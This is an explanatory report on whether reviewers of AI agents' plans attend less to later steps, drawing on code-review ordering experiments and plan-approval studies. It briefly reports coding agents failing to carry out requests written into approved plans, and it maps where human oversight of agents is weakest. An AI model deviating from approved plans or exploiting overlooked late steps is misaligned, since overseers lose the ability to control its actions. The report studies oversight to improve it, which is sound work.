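# Do people who approve AI agents' plans look mainly at the first steps?

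## What plan approval is and what counts as a distant step

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions with tools, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) distinguishes agents from chatbots by a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and starts again, until it has finished or needs to ask a person something. Mistakes in this loop can do more harm than a chatbot's errors, which often go no further than the text on the screen. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists deleted files, leaked secrets and unintended transfers among the possible results of mistakes by agents that operate real software.

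Plan approval is one way to keep a person in charge of an AI agent. The agent writes out the steps it intends to take, and a person accepts, changes or rejects the plan before the agent carries out any of it. Coding agents, which write and change software, have made the practice common, and much of the research is about them.

It is uncertain whether people read every step of such plans with equal care. A reviewer might study the first few steps, find them sensible, and skip the later ones, which may include an action that nobody can undo.

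### From request to approved plan

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a plan mode in which the agent explores a project without editing its source code. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) gives the example of a developer who asks for a feature that needs a new component on the screen. The agent reads related files to see where the component belongs, searches for the code those files depend on, and runs commands to trace how data travels between the interface and the server. Then it drafts a plan describing which files it intends to change and how. In *Plan Mode*, the equivalent in the coding tool Cursor, the agent asks clarifying questions before it does this research.

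The reviewer receives the plan as a document. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners and found that the most common form was a single text file that the developer refined by chatting with the agent. Such a plan can contain many proposed changes, assumptions and technical details, with no indication of which ones need a person's attention.

According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the approval screen normally offers three choices: approve the plan and let the agent proceed in "auto mode", approve it and check each edit by hand, or tell the agent to keep planning. The reviewer can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it. With xAI's *Plan Mode*, a reviewer can comment on a line or range of lines before approving the plan or asking for changes. Both tools therefore let people respond to a single step, but approval covers the whole plan, even if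 the reviewer didn't read to the end.

The choice also determines how much the person will see afterwards. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in the person's place, and routine permission requests stop. xAI's agent shows the plan even to users who have turned on automatic approval for everything else, but automatic approval resumes once plan mode ends. For people who work this way, the plan may be their last chance to see a late step before the agent carries it out.

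### Permission prompts and finished work

A permission prompt is a request to approve one action just before the agent takes it. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent stops for one before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The person judges a single action, and everything leading up to it has already happened. But a task with dozens of actions can produce dozens of prompts, and users sometimes tune them out. Anthropic presents plan mode as an answer to this problem. In plan mode, the person reviews the overall strategy instead of individual actions, so they have to judge everything at once and picture situations that do not exist yet.

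Reviewing finished work is also different from approving a plan. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning together with the agent, watching it run, and reviewing the result. Someone who reviews a result can run tests, read the diff (a line-by-line record of what changed), and catch errors that no plan could reveal. In the formative study for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), the most frequent agent error was a mismatch between the action the agent listed and the action shown in the screenshot, and a plan reviewer has no screenshot to compare with the list.

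Waiting to correct a plan until the agent has carried it out means redoing work. A training lesson, Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, argues for plans because corrections take less time before the code exists than once a reviewer is looking at a complete change. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone at all.

In practice, the two kinds of review overlap. Several of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed judged the finished work largely by the plan, assuming that the agent had followed it. But agents don't always follow the plan. Felder and colleagues checked whether the resulting code reflected requests that participants had got written into their approved plans. With the built-in plan modes of Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, the agents followed 11 of 18 such requests, compared with 31 of 33 with the researchers'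 own planning tool. A developer who skips a step when reading the plan, and then treats the plan as a record of what the agent did, may never review that step.

### A plan in twelve steps

Take a company that asks an agent to move its customer records to a new database. The agent explores the system and comes back with this plan:

1. List the programs that use the old customer table.
2. Create the new database.
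3. Copy across the records of all customers who have ordered in the past two years.
4. Check that the number of records copied equals the number selected.
5. Switch the nightly backup to the new database and clear out the old backup files.
6. Connect the test website to the new database and run the tests.
7. Connect the live website to the new database.
8. Watch for errors for seven days.
9. Delete the old table.
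10. Draft an email telling customers that their accounts have moved.
11. Send the email to every customer in the new database.
12. Write a summary of the work.

This plan loses the records of customers who have not ordered for two years, though no single line looks alarming. Step 3 leaves those customers out, step 5 removes the backups that still held their records, and step 9 deletes the originals. The check at step 4 passes because it compares the copy with the selection, not with the whole table. Those customers are also unlikely to write in and ask, because they will not get the email at step 11.

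Step 9 is "distant" from the reviewer in three ways. The first is page distance, which is how far down the displayed plan a step appears. Here, step 9 is on the ninth line. If the agent had added file names and commands to the first eight steps, the deletion might be on the third page, and a reader who stopped after one page would not see it.

Execution distance is how many actions, or how much time, will pass before the agent carries out a step. Eight steps and a little over a week separate approval from the deletion. A reviewer may care less about something that far off, or may expect to learn more before then. That expectation has some basis, since Chen and colleagues point out that a tool's state sometimes becomes visible only after the agent has used it.

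Causal distance is how many earlier steps a reviewer must combine to see what a step will bring about. The lost records have a causal distance of two, because a reviewer can see the loss at step 9 only by keeping steps 3 and 5 in mind. If step 11 instead put every customer's address in the "To" line, that email would go out after the deletion and appear lower on the page, but its causal distance would be zero because a reviewer could see the privacy breach from that step alone.

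In an ordinary numbered plan the three tend to rise together. Small changes to the plan pull them apart:

| Version of the plan | Page distance of the deletion | Execution distance | Causal distance of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | Ninth line | Eight steps, over a week | Two earlier steps |
| The deletion also appears in a summary at the top | First line | Eight steps, over a week | Two earlier steps |
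| Step 8 lasts ten minutes | Ninth line | Eight steps, perhaps an hour or two | Two earlier steps |
| Step 9 adds "including records that exist nowhere else" | Ninth line | Eight steps, over a week | None |

The separation matters because a reviewer who approves the plan as written could have failed in different ways. One reviewer might have stopped reading at step 6. Another might have read step 9 but given little thought to an event a week away. A third might have read every line carefully without connecting step 9 to step 3. Moving the deletion to the top of the page would help the first reviewer but might do nothing for the third.

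It is also unclear where the flaw in the example is. Chen and colleagues distinguish the point at which a failure becomes visible from the point at which someone or something introduced the condition for it. By that distinction, the flaw is introduced at step 3 and becomes visible at step 9, so even a person who read only the first four lines would have read part of the problem. Measuring the effect of position cleanly requires a flaw contained entirely in one step.

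### The claim, stated precisely

Let *d*(*k*) be the chance that a reviewer notices a flaw placed in step *k*. Near-term bias means that *d*(*k*) falls as *k* rises, when the kind and severity of the flaw stay the same.

Suppose the flaw is an extra instruction to post the customer list at a public web address. In an invented example, 70 of 100 reviewers catch it at step 2 and 45 of another 100 catch it at step 10. Then *d*(2) is about 0.70, *d*(10) is about 0.45, and there is a near-term bias for that flaw. The flaw must be the same at both steps, which rules out many comparisons. Deleting the old table at step 2, before the agent has copied anything, is a much more obvious error than deleting it at step 9, so a higher detection rate at step 2 would be weak evidence that position matters.

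The definition has two limits. First, it fits poorly when the fault is an omission, because a missing step has no line of its own for a reviewer to look at. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) introduced faults of this kind into plans, along with unnecessary, incorrect and misordered steps. Second, a falling *d*(*k*) does not prove carelessness, since a reviewer may intend to examine the later steps when the agent reaches them.

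### Why the usual measures are indirect

Detection is hard to observe outside an experiment because nobody has a full list of the flaws that reviewers missed. Researchers and companies can more easily count comments, time the reading, or record how often people approve plans. All three measures depend on *d*(*k*), but also on other things.

Comments first. Leaving aside remarks that are not about flaws, the expected number of comments on step *k* per plan is roughly

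*p*(*k*) × *d*(*k*) × *r*(*k*),

where *p*(*k*) is the chance that step *k* has a flaw and *r*(*k*) is the chance that a reviewer who notices one bothers to report it. Imagine 100 plans in which step 2 is faulty 20 times and step 10 only 5 times. Reviewers catch 60% of the flaws at either step and report all they catch. Step 2 then draws 12 comments and step 10 draws 3. The drop looks like near-term bias, but *d*(*k*) is flat and the later step simply had fewer flaws. The reverse can happen too: if agents make more mistakes in later steps, a steady flow of comments down the page could hide a falling detection rate.

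The term *r*(*k*) is also a problem because it changes with the interface. Felder and colleagues had 16 developers review one plan in an ordinary plan mode and another in a tool where they could click on a passage and comment beside it. The developers made 54 separate requests or remarks in plan mode and 83 in the commenting tool, but sent the plan back for revision 21 times in each. They may have noticed more with the commenting tool, or they may have spoken up more because it was less work, and we can't separate these explanations using the totals. The 83 also include 17 requests for clarification and 8 endorsements, which aren't about flaws.

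Reading time has a similar weakness. In the same experiment, the time from first plan to approval averaged 18.0 minutes with the new tool and 8.2 with the ordinary plan modes, but this included time the agent spent revising. A short quiz afterwards on the plan and the software showed no significant difference in comprehension. The tool also logged how long each section of the plan was on the screen, which is a better measure, though a reader may be thinking about a different section from the one displayed. Steps also differ in how much reading they need. A reviewer who spends only two seconds on "Delete the old table" may still have understood what it does.

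Approval rates are the crudest of the three. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The fatigue may well be real, but the percentage can't establish it, because if 93% of the requested actions were harmless, a perfectly attentive person would also accept 93%. Approval rates for whole plans also contain no information about individual steps. Felder and colleagues cite a system called HULA, whose users approved 82% of the coding plans it successfully generated, but we can't tell from that rate whether the approvers read to the end, or which steps bothered the people who declined.

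### What a direct test would need

A direct test would randomly assign reviewers to see the same flaw in either an early or a late step. If the groups are large enough, a difference in detection must come from the flaw's position. The flaw has to mean the same thing in both positions, which is more or less true of the instruction to publish the customer list but not of the deletion of the old table. This experiment would still change page distance and execution distance together. To separate them, the experimenters would have to vary the layout while keeping the order of execution fixed, or change the waiting time without changing the layout.

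No study found so far has done this with an agent's plan. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) comes close in one respect. The researchers gave 20 professionals at a large technology company a data-analysis plan containing deliberate errors and asked them to improve it without help from AI. One researcher then recorded which errors each person had caught. This gives a real detection rate, the share of reviewers who notice a given error, without the guesswork of counting comments. But everyone started from the same plan, so if few people caught an error near the end, there is no way to tell whether they missed it because it came late or because it was hard to spot. The experiment by Ghosh and colleagues was much larger, with 214 participants, but has the same limitation because the plans and their errors were set in advance.

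In the neighbouring field of code review, an experiment randomly varied the order in which reviewers saw files. But the reviewers were reading finished code, so a file's position didn't represent how far in the future an action would happen. Most of the other evidence is even less direct: interviews, logs of what people corrected, and laboratory studies of how far ahead people can follow a sequence of actions.

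## Whether material shown later gets less scrutiny in code review

Code review is the closest activity to plan approval that researchers have studied on a large scale. A developer proposes a change, and a colleague reads it and comments before it becomes part of the project. Developers on GitHub, a widely used code-sharing site, call such a proposal a pull request. It often changes several files, which the site lists in alphabetical order. A file's name has little to do with how much checking it needs, so researchers can use this order as a rough natural test of whether people read the bottom of a list less carefully than the top.

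Many reviewers follow the displayed file order, but loosely, so a file's position only roughly indicates when someone read it. Bacchelli (2022) reported that reviewers started with the first file shown in more than half of reviews, and that almost 40% of moves went to the next file in order. In *Breaking the Alphabet*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) surveyed 1,355 developers, and 42.4% said they went through files in the displayed order. Others started with the core logic or kept related files together. In *Not One to Rule Them All*, Bouraffa, Brandt and colleagues (2025) checked the order of comments in 23,241 pull requests and found that in 44.6% of them the reviewer had jumped back up the list at least once. Even in those reviews, the order of comments was closer to alphabetical when more files had comments.

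### Comments thin out down the list

The largest body of evidence on position comes from *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022). They collected 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects, and 26,685 of these had review comments from people rather than bots. They counted only the first comment in each discussion thread, since a long discussion can add many comments to one file. Most pull requests had ten files or fewer, and the analysis focused on those with two to ten.

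Files further down tended to get fewer comments, but the correlation between position and number of comments was weak. It was −0.203 over the whole life of a pull request and −0.152 for comments on the first version submitted (0 would mean no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one).

Later files might also get fewer comments because more of them are test files, which contain code that checks whether the main program works. Test files attract fewer comments and tend to come late in the alphabet. Fregnan and colleagues therefore built a statistical model that accounted for whether a file was a test, how many lines the author had added and deleted, and how many people had commented on the pull request. Later files were still less likely to get any comment, and those that did get comments got fewer. The estimated odds of getting any comment were about a quarter lower for the last of five files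 than for the first. Being a test file had a larger effect, roughly halving the odds.

Derek Jones fitted his own model to the same data in a Shape of Code blog post, *Impact of number of files on number of review comments*. Among pull requests with fewer than ten files and at least one comment, he found that the number of comments fell by about 16% from each file to the next. At that rate, the fifth file gets about half as many comments as the first, and the ninth gets about a quarter as many.

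This average doesn't show how individual reviewers behave. Comments would fall by 16% per file if 16% of the remaining reviewers gave up after each file and the rest kept reading with full care. They would fall just as fast if nobody gave up but every reviewer became 16% less attentive with each file. The difference matters for fixing the problem, because reviewers who give up never see the late files, while reviewers who lose attention see them and miss things. The model also left 64% of the variation in comments unexplained, so many reviews look nothing like the curve. In *An Empirical Study on Code Review Activity Prediction* (Olewicki, Habchi and Adams, 2024), experienced developers reviewed changes to five files in alphabetical order, and the files drew 27%, 15%, 16%, 23% and 15% of the comments. This is not a steady decline, though there were only 65 comments, so the rise at the fourth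 file may be noise.

At least two commenting habits also exaggerate the advantage of files at the top of the list. In 8 of 100 pull requests that Fregnan and colleagues checked by hand, a reviewer had left one comment asking the author to fix every later instance of the same problem. The reviewer had presumably noticed the later flaws but left no separate comments on them. Some developers surveyed by Rahman and colleagues said they had commented on an early file and then found that a later file made the comment irrelevant. Such comments add to the early file's count even though they identify no problem.

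The pattern also appears outside open-source projects, but it is weaker. In *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process*, Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues (2023) mined 51,566 reviews of IntelliJ IDEA, a JetBrains programming tool, and analysed the 9,475 that had usable comments and more than one file. The correlation was −0.121. They also compared the alphabetical list with a random shuffle, using a score that is 1 if the first file with a comment is at the top, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on. The alphabetical list averaged 0.537, and a shuffle would have averaged 0.491. The difference could mean that reviewers favoured the top of the page, or that the files that needed comments had names early in the alphabet. The comparison made no adjustment for test files.

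### The same flaw in the first and last file

To avoid relying on comment counts, Fregnan and colleagues ran an experiment with planted flaws. They wrote a change to five Java files of 44 to 63 lines each and put one flaw in each of two files. Of the 106 participants, 56 saw one flawed file first and the other last, and 50 saw those two swapped. The researchers renamed the files so that the list was alphabetical in both versions. Participants didn't know that anyone had planted flaws, and they decided for themselves when to stop.

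One flaw, the "corner case", was in a function that sets discounts. According to its documentation, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 got 10% off, but the code gave level 2 customers no discount. A reviewer could find this only by comparing the documentation with the code. The flaw was found by 34 of 56 reviewers (61%) when the file with this function came first, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last. A gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.011).

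The odds of finding the flaw (the number of people who found it divided by the number who didn't) were 64% lower when it came last than when it came first. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) quotes this figure as if it applied to bugs in general, but it applies only to the corner case.

The other flaw was a "missing break". In a list of shipping charges by country, the entry for the UK lacked the instruction that ends it, so the program went on to apply the default charge as well. Of the people who had this flaw in the first file, 26 of 50 (52%) found it, compared with 24 of 56 (43%) of those who had it in the last. The difference is in the same direction as for the other flaw, but chance could easily have produced it (p = 0.346).

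So position affected whether reviewers found the corner case, but the experiment doesn't settle whether it affected finding the missing break. The published counts give a rough 95% interval of 0.7 to 3.1 for the odds ratio of finding the missing break in the first file compared with the last. That range includes 1, which would mean no effect, and 2.75, the ratio for the corner case. Jones reanalysed the experiment and found that the type of flaw made no significant difference.

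Fregnan and colleagues suggest that the missing `break` statement takes less thought to spot. Experienced Java programmers look for it as a pattern, and one participant described checking for it out of habit after making the mistake before. That explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it, and position may not affect the two flaws differently.

The results are clearer when combined, because every participant had one flaw in the first file and one in the last. Of the 50 people who found exactly one flaw, 34 found the one in the first file and 16 found the one in the last.

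Jones was less impressed. In his model, a flaw's being in the first file raised the chance of detection as much as three years of Java experience did, but the model explained almost none of the variation in who found what. A flaw's position is a poor predictor of whether a particular person will catch it, but across many reviews a drop in detection from 61% to 36% would let through a lot of flaws. A limit that matters more for plans is that the researchers put no flaws in the second, third or fourth file, so the study can't show whether detection falls gradually, drops sharply near the end, or is high only for whatever comes first.

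### When tests come first

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Test-Driven Code Review* (2019), Spadini, Palomba and colleagues asked 92 developers to review code changes containing planted flaws. One group saw the test code first, another saw the production code (the code that does the program's actual work) first, and a third saw only the production code. Reviewers in the first two groups could switch between the two kinds of code as often as they liked. The flaws were either bugs, which make the program do the wrong thing, or maintainability issues, such as misleading names, which make the code harder to work on later.

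People who started with the tests found 40% of the bugs in the tests, compared with 17% for people who started with the production code. However, they found 8% of the maintainability issues in the production code, compared with 21% for those who started there. The table shows these results beside those of Fregnan and colleagues.

| Planted flaw | Found when its file or code came first | Found when it came later | Statistically clear? |
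|---|---|---|---|
| Corner case (Fregnan and colleagues) | 61% | 36% | Yes |
| Missing break (Fregnan and colleagues) | 52% | 43% | No |
| Bugs in tests (Spadini and colleagues) | 40% | 17% | Yes |
| Maintainability issues in production code (Spadini and colleagues) | 21% | 8% | Yes |
| Bugs in production code (Spadini and colleagues) | 33% | 28% | No |
| Maintainability issues in tests (Spadini and colleagues) | 18% | 13% | No |

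All six differences run in the same direction, and three are large. But the two experiments aren't interchangeable, because Spadini and colleagues hid the second part behind a button, which is a stronger deterrent to reading it than placing it further down a page. Reading tests first may also change what a person understands about the production code, regardless of how tired or attentive they are.

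The row for bugs in production code is the encouraging one, because reviewers missed few or no more of these bugs when the production code came second. These are probably the flaws reviewers care about most. In a separate survey by Spadini and colleagues, many developers said tests were less important than production code, and one would rather review production code carefully and tests sloppily than the reverse. Reviewers may carefully check what they think is important wherever it appears, and give other material less scrutiny when it comes later.

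### Whether bugs slip through further down

If reviewers miss more bugs in later files, those files should need more fixes afterwards. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman and colleagues looked for this pattern in 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. They counted a file as having a hidden bug if the next pull request to change it was a bug fix, identified by words such as "bug", "fix" or "crash" in the description. The rate was 56.7% for files shown first and 61.5% for files shown thirtieth.

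That is a very small difference for such a long list, and even this much may not be due to position. First files come from pull requests of every size, but thirtieth files come only from those with at least thirty files, and size was itself related to the rate of later fixes. The measure is also crude, because it labels more than half of all files as buggy and the later fix may concern a bug that was there long before the review. A weak result from such a measure doesn't overturn the experiments, but it makes it harder to argue that file order is a major source of bugs in real projects, where automated tests and later use also catch mistakes.

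In the same data, files that later needed a fix had 17% higher odds of having received a comment, after allowing for the size of the pull request. Reviewers were evidently drawn to files with problems, but their comments didn't get all the problems fixed. Each extra file in a pull request lowered the odds that any given file would get a comment by about 8.7%. The model behind this figure didn't include a file's position in the list, so the drop could be spread over the whole list or fall mostly at the bottom. If it is spread over the whole list, people might read even the first step of a longer plan less carefully.

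### Why later files might get less

Reviewers themselves blame fatigue for giving later files less scrutiny. "By the time I reach the bottom, I'm tired," one developer told Rahman and colleagues, and another admitted to skipping files when too tired. Fatigue may well be the reason in a forty-file change at the end of the day. It fits the experiments less well, because reviews in the study by Spadini and colleagues averaged about seven minutes and order still made a difference. A narrower idea from psychology, attention decrement, fits better. It is the tendency to pay less attention to later items in a sequence, and it doesn't require exhaustion.

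A shortage of time could have the same effect as fatigue. Spadini and colleagues set no time limit, so order can matter without a deadline, but reviewers may have set their own limits. Average review times were similar for people who began with tests (7 minutes 11 seconds) and people who began with production code (6 minutes 27 seconds), but what they found was quite different. They seem to have had a rough amount of effort in mind and put more of it into whatever they saw first. Several developers interviewed for the same study said they had to prioritise because time was short.

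There is no sign that the result comes from people stopping once they have found a flaw, feeling that they have done their job. If it did, those who found the flaw in the first file should have been less likely to find the one in the last. In the counts published by Fregnan and colleagues, 26 of the 60 people who found the first-file flaw (43%) also found the last-file flaw, compared with 16 of the 46 who missed the first (35%). Skilled reviewers are more likely to find both, which could mask some early stopping.

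Reviewers' working memory, the small store in which people hold information while using it, might also fill up as they go. *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, reports an experiment with 50 participants. According to Fregnan and colleagues, the experiment linked working memory to finding flaws spread over several places in the code, and only weakly to finding other kinds. Working memory would then better explain why reviewers miss connections between files than why they miss a flaw that sits entirely in one file, as both flaws in Fregnan and colleagues' study did.

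Data on what people looked at would help to separate these causes. In the five-file experiment, the first file was on participants' screens for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Most people evidently reached the last file, or at least scrolled to it. Some of the extra time on the first file may have gone to working out what the whole change was about. An eye tracker would give a better record than time on screen, but recent eye-tracking studies of code review have covered other questions, such as how people review code labelled as the work of a language model (*Same Scrutiny, More Time*, 2026) or how urgency and reputation affect trust (*An Eye for Trust*, 2026). The search for this report found no eye-tracking study of file position and no repeat of the five-file experiment.

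Asking reviewers whether position affects them is no substitute for measuring its effect. After Fregnan and colleagues had shown participants the two flaws, about three quarters said that position had not affected whether they found them. In a survey by Rahman and colleagues, 63.9% of developers were concerned or unsure about whether file order affects their ability to find bugs, but most of that group answered "maybe", and only about 8% gave a definite yes.

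### Putting the risky files first

If reviewers read the top of the list most carefully, an obvious remedy is to put the files that need careful reading there. Bagirov and colleagues simulated this by sorting the IntelliJ files by size of change, largest first, and checking where the files with comments fell. This order scored 0.560 on the measure described earlier, against 0.538 for alphabetical order. The improvement was larger for files written in Kotlin (0.538 against 0.448) and negligible for those in Java. However, no reviewer saw the new order. The comments came from people reading alphabetical lists, which probably biased the comparison in favour of alphabetical order.

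Olewicki and colleagues had 29 professional developers carry out 55 reviews of real changes to their company's software, each with five files. In about half of the reviews, the list began with the files that had needed a comment or revision when the change was originally reviewed. In the rest, the list was alphabetical. Reviewers made 23% more comments per review when the problem files came first, in the same median time of 11.4 minutes. They commented on 28% of the problem files, compared with 20% when the list was alphabetical.

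This is the most direct evidence that reordering helps, but the researchers knew from the records which files had caused problems, and a real tool would have to guess. The new order also widened the gap between the top and bottom files, with the last two drawing about 11% of the comments, compared with 38% under alphabetical order. That is fine if the bottom files are harmless, but a tool that misjudged a dangerous file would put it where people look least. Even with hindsight, reviewers left no comment on nearly three quarters of the known problem files, so better ordering can't make up for everything that people miss.

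Another option is to let reviewers choose the order in which they read files. Bouraffa and colleagues found that reviewers who departed from alphabetical order commented on 42.1% of the files, compared with 39.0% for those who kept to it. The difference is small, and more conscientious reviewers may be more likely to depart from alphabetical order.

### From files to plan steps

The files in a pull request differ in page distance but not in execution distance, because they all take effect together. In the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, each flaw was also contained in a single file, so its causal distance was zero wherever it appeared. This makes the experiment unusually clean evidence about page distance. Reviewers can read material further down the page less well even when it is neither remote in time nor hard to piece together.

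The size of the effect in a plan is much less certain. The five files totaled between 220 and 315 lines of code. The twelve-step database plan fits on one screen, and a person might read all of it with equal care. A coding agent's plan with several pages of file names and commands is closer to what the reviewers read. The reviewers were also reading a stranger's invented program, whereas someone approving a plan has usually asked for the work and knows what the result should be.

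The kind of flaw probably matters too. Step 3 of the database plan, which copies only customers who have ordered in the past two years, resembles the discount error because it looks fine until someone compares it with what the company wants. An instruction to post the customer list at a public address is more like the missing break, because it looks wrong on sight. If Fregnan and colleagues are right about why their two flaws gave different results, moving a step like the first one later in the plan would reduce its chance of being caught more than moving one like the second.

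Order may also matter less in code review than in plan review. An alphabetical list of files gives reviewers no reason to read in order, so many go straight to whichever file looks important. The steps of a plan build on each other, and step 9 makes little sense to someone who hasn't read the first eight. More plan reviewers would therefore read the late steps last, when they have less attention left.

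People may also neglect late steps because those steps are further from being carried out. But people who know that deletions and mass emails tend to come at the end of a plan may look there first.

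## How people read and correct agent plans before approving them

Researchers have also directly studied how people review agents' plans, though on a much smaller scale than code review. These studies show how readily people accept flawed plans, what they change when they can edit the plans, and how developers say they read them.

### A test with everyday tasks

The largest experiment, *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), gave 248 online participants six everyday tasks to complete with an agent: exchanging currency, paying off a credit card, booking a TV repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The agent wrote a numbered plan for each task and then carried it out in a simulation. It ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model far weaker than today's.

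The study used a 2 by 2 design. About half of the participants could edit each plan before the agent started, and the rest had to use it unchanged. Within each half, some people could check and correct every action as the agent worked, while others only received the result. Each of the four groups had 60 to 64 people.

After the planning stage, participants were asked whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome, and answered yes or no. The researchers rated every plan from 1 to 5. They called an answer "calibrated" if the participant trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted a plan rated below 5.

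Three of the agent's original plans were sound and three were flawed. Between 75% and 97% of each group gave a calibrated answer for the sound plans, compared with between 3% and 27% for the flawed plans.

Participants trusted most plans, and a plan's quality made almost no difference. Their high scores on the sound plans therefore don't show that they could recognise a good plan, because someone who trusted every plan would score 100% on the sound plans and 0% on the flawed ones. The published scores for the two groups that couldn't edit average out to 87% of people trusting the flawed plans and 87% trusting the sound ones. Across all four groups, the correlation between trusting a plan and its quality was only 0.056.

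### Where the flaws were

The appendix to *Plan-Then-Execute* prints all six plans, so we can see which steps the flaws were in.

The credit card plan was missing a step near the start to look up the full card number, since the user had given only the last five digits. The currency plan put two exchanges into its second and last step. The system could perform only one action per main step, as a tutorial had explained, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. Participants needed to split the step in two. In the repair plan, the last of four steps was to send the user the reservation number. No available tool could do that, and in the run shown in the appendix, the agent submitted the repair request a second time instead. Participants needed to delete the step.

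| Task | Flaw in the plan | Position | Calibrated answers, by group | Correct results with no user involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | No step to look up the full card number | Near the start | 11–21% | 78% |
| Currency | Two transactions in one step | Last of two steps | 11–27% | 0% |
| TV repair | A step that no tool could perform | Last of four steps | 3–10% | 44% |
| Alarms | None | | 80–97% | 95% |
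| Flights | None | | 82–90% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | None | | 75–85% | 6% |

The three plans had different kinds of flaws, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of a flaw's position. People did worst on the repair plan, whose flaw was at the very end, and near-term bias could have caused that. But they did about as well on the currency plan, whose flaw was also in the last step, as on the credit card plan, which was missing a step near the start. The plans were also only 12 to 18 lines long, including sub-steps, so even the last line wasn't far from the first.

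The low scores don't prove that people read carelessly, because all three flaws were mismatches between the plan and the agent's tools. Someone could read every line of the repair plan and still miss the flaw unless they opened a separate list of available actions and noticed that none of them sent messages. In the twelve-step database plan, by contrast, a reviewer can see from the plan itself that the deletion destroys records.

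The scoring also has a problem, because the question was about the outcome but the researchers scored answers against the quality of the written plan. The credit card plan produced the right result 78% of the time without help, so trusting it was reasonable. The plan for the trip to Japan was sound, but the agent usually chose the wrong itinerary when carrying it out. Only 6% of runs came out right, but a participant who correctly doubted the plan would have lost the point.

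The currency plan is the clearest case because it never worked unless someone edited it, yet between 80% and 89% of the people who couldn't edit it said they trusted it.

### What people changed

Editing might have revealed closer reading if people had just answered the trust question lazily. Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. They deleted steps 394 times, added steps 183 times and split steps 126 times. They could also retype the text.

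Editing made the plans slightly worse. Unedited plans had an average rating of 3.8, compared with 3.6 and 3.7 in the two groups that could edit. Most of the decline was in the sound plans, whose ratings fell from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. On the alarm task, the agent succeeded in 95% and 89% of runs when nobody could edit the plan, and in 75% and 82% when people could.

Editing did help with the currency plan. The agent never completed that task from the original plan, but it succeeded in 10% and 13% of runs in the groups that could edit. So roughly one person in nine noticed the problem and fixed it well enough for the task to succeed. This is the experiment's closest measure of how often people noticed the problem, but it's probably too low, since some may have noticed it and failed to fix it.

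He and colleagues think the plans were persuasive because they were clearly structured and covered most of what the user had asked for. Effort may also have mattered, since participants who could edit the plans reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration than those who couldn't. One called the planning "really challenging" and mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine". Another complained that the plans were far too detailed.

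He and colleagues counted edits by type but not by step number, so their results don't show whether people concentrated on the early steps. Their data is on GitHub, so someone may be able to recount the edits by position. The three sound plans would be the best ones to check because they needed no edits, whereas edits to the flawed plans should cluster around the flaw. If people changed the early steps of the sound plans much more than the late ones, that would suggest they were paying more attention to the early steps.

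### When the rules are on the page

People judge plans more accurately when they have everything they need to check them. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed 30 people short plans for a robot moving balls between rooms. The participants knew where everything started and where it had to end up. A language model had written two of the plans, one right and one wrong. People judged an average of 1.52 of these two correctly, compared with the 1 expected from guessing.

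That is far from perfect for a small puzzle with a bonus for correct answers, but it shows that these people could tell good plans from bad ones to some extent. A likely reason they did better than the participants in *Plan-Then-Execute*, who could barely tell the difference, is that the robot puzzle was self-contained, whereas the errands depended on what the agent's tools could do. The puzzle also explicitly asked people to accept or reject plans, which may have made them more suspicious.

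In another part of the experiment, participants chose one of two lines in the plan, and the language model rewrote everything from that line on. Participants then judged an average of 1.38 of two plans correctly, a drop that chance could explain. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed the rewrite had fixed the plan. They don't report whether people missed more errors in later steps.

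### How developers describe their reading

Results from experiments with errands may not apply to people who approve plans at work. Before building their planning tool, Waypoint, Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners who worked on things like distributed systems and machine learning. Nine of them worked at large software companies.

Six of the ten said they skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them, or got through review without much thought. One would read at most a page before accepting. Another spent less than five minutes on a plan but then inspected the resulting code line by line. A third person said an agent's repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

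Five people had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could reverse the changes later or expected to check the result. But the person who read at most one page said that reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes when deploying the software.

This is the most direct account in the interviews of someone missing part of a plan and suffering the consequences. It would fit near-term bias if the skipped section came after the first page, but Felder and colleagues don't say where it was. People also skip sections in the middle of a document because those sections look routine.

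The practitioners planned more for large features, unfamiliar systems and sensitive components, and often gave small changes straight to the agent without a plan. So the people who admitted to skimming may not skim the plans that matter most. But plans for large features are probably longer, so someone who reads only one page would leave more of them unread.

Some practitioners relied on the plan much more heavily. One barely reviewed the finished code after seeing the changes described in the plan. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers, and at least five had the same habit. "I just look at the plan," one said, and explained that they objected if they disliked something and didn't care what the agent did in between.

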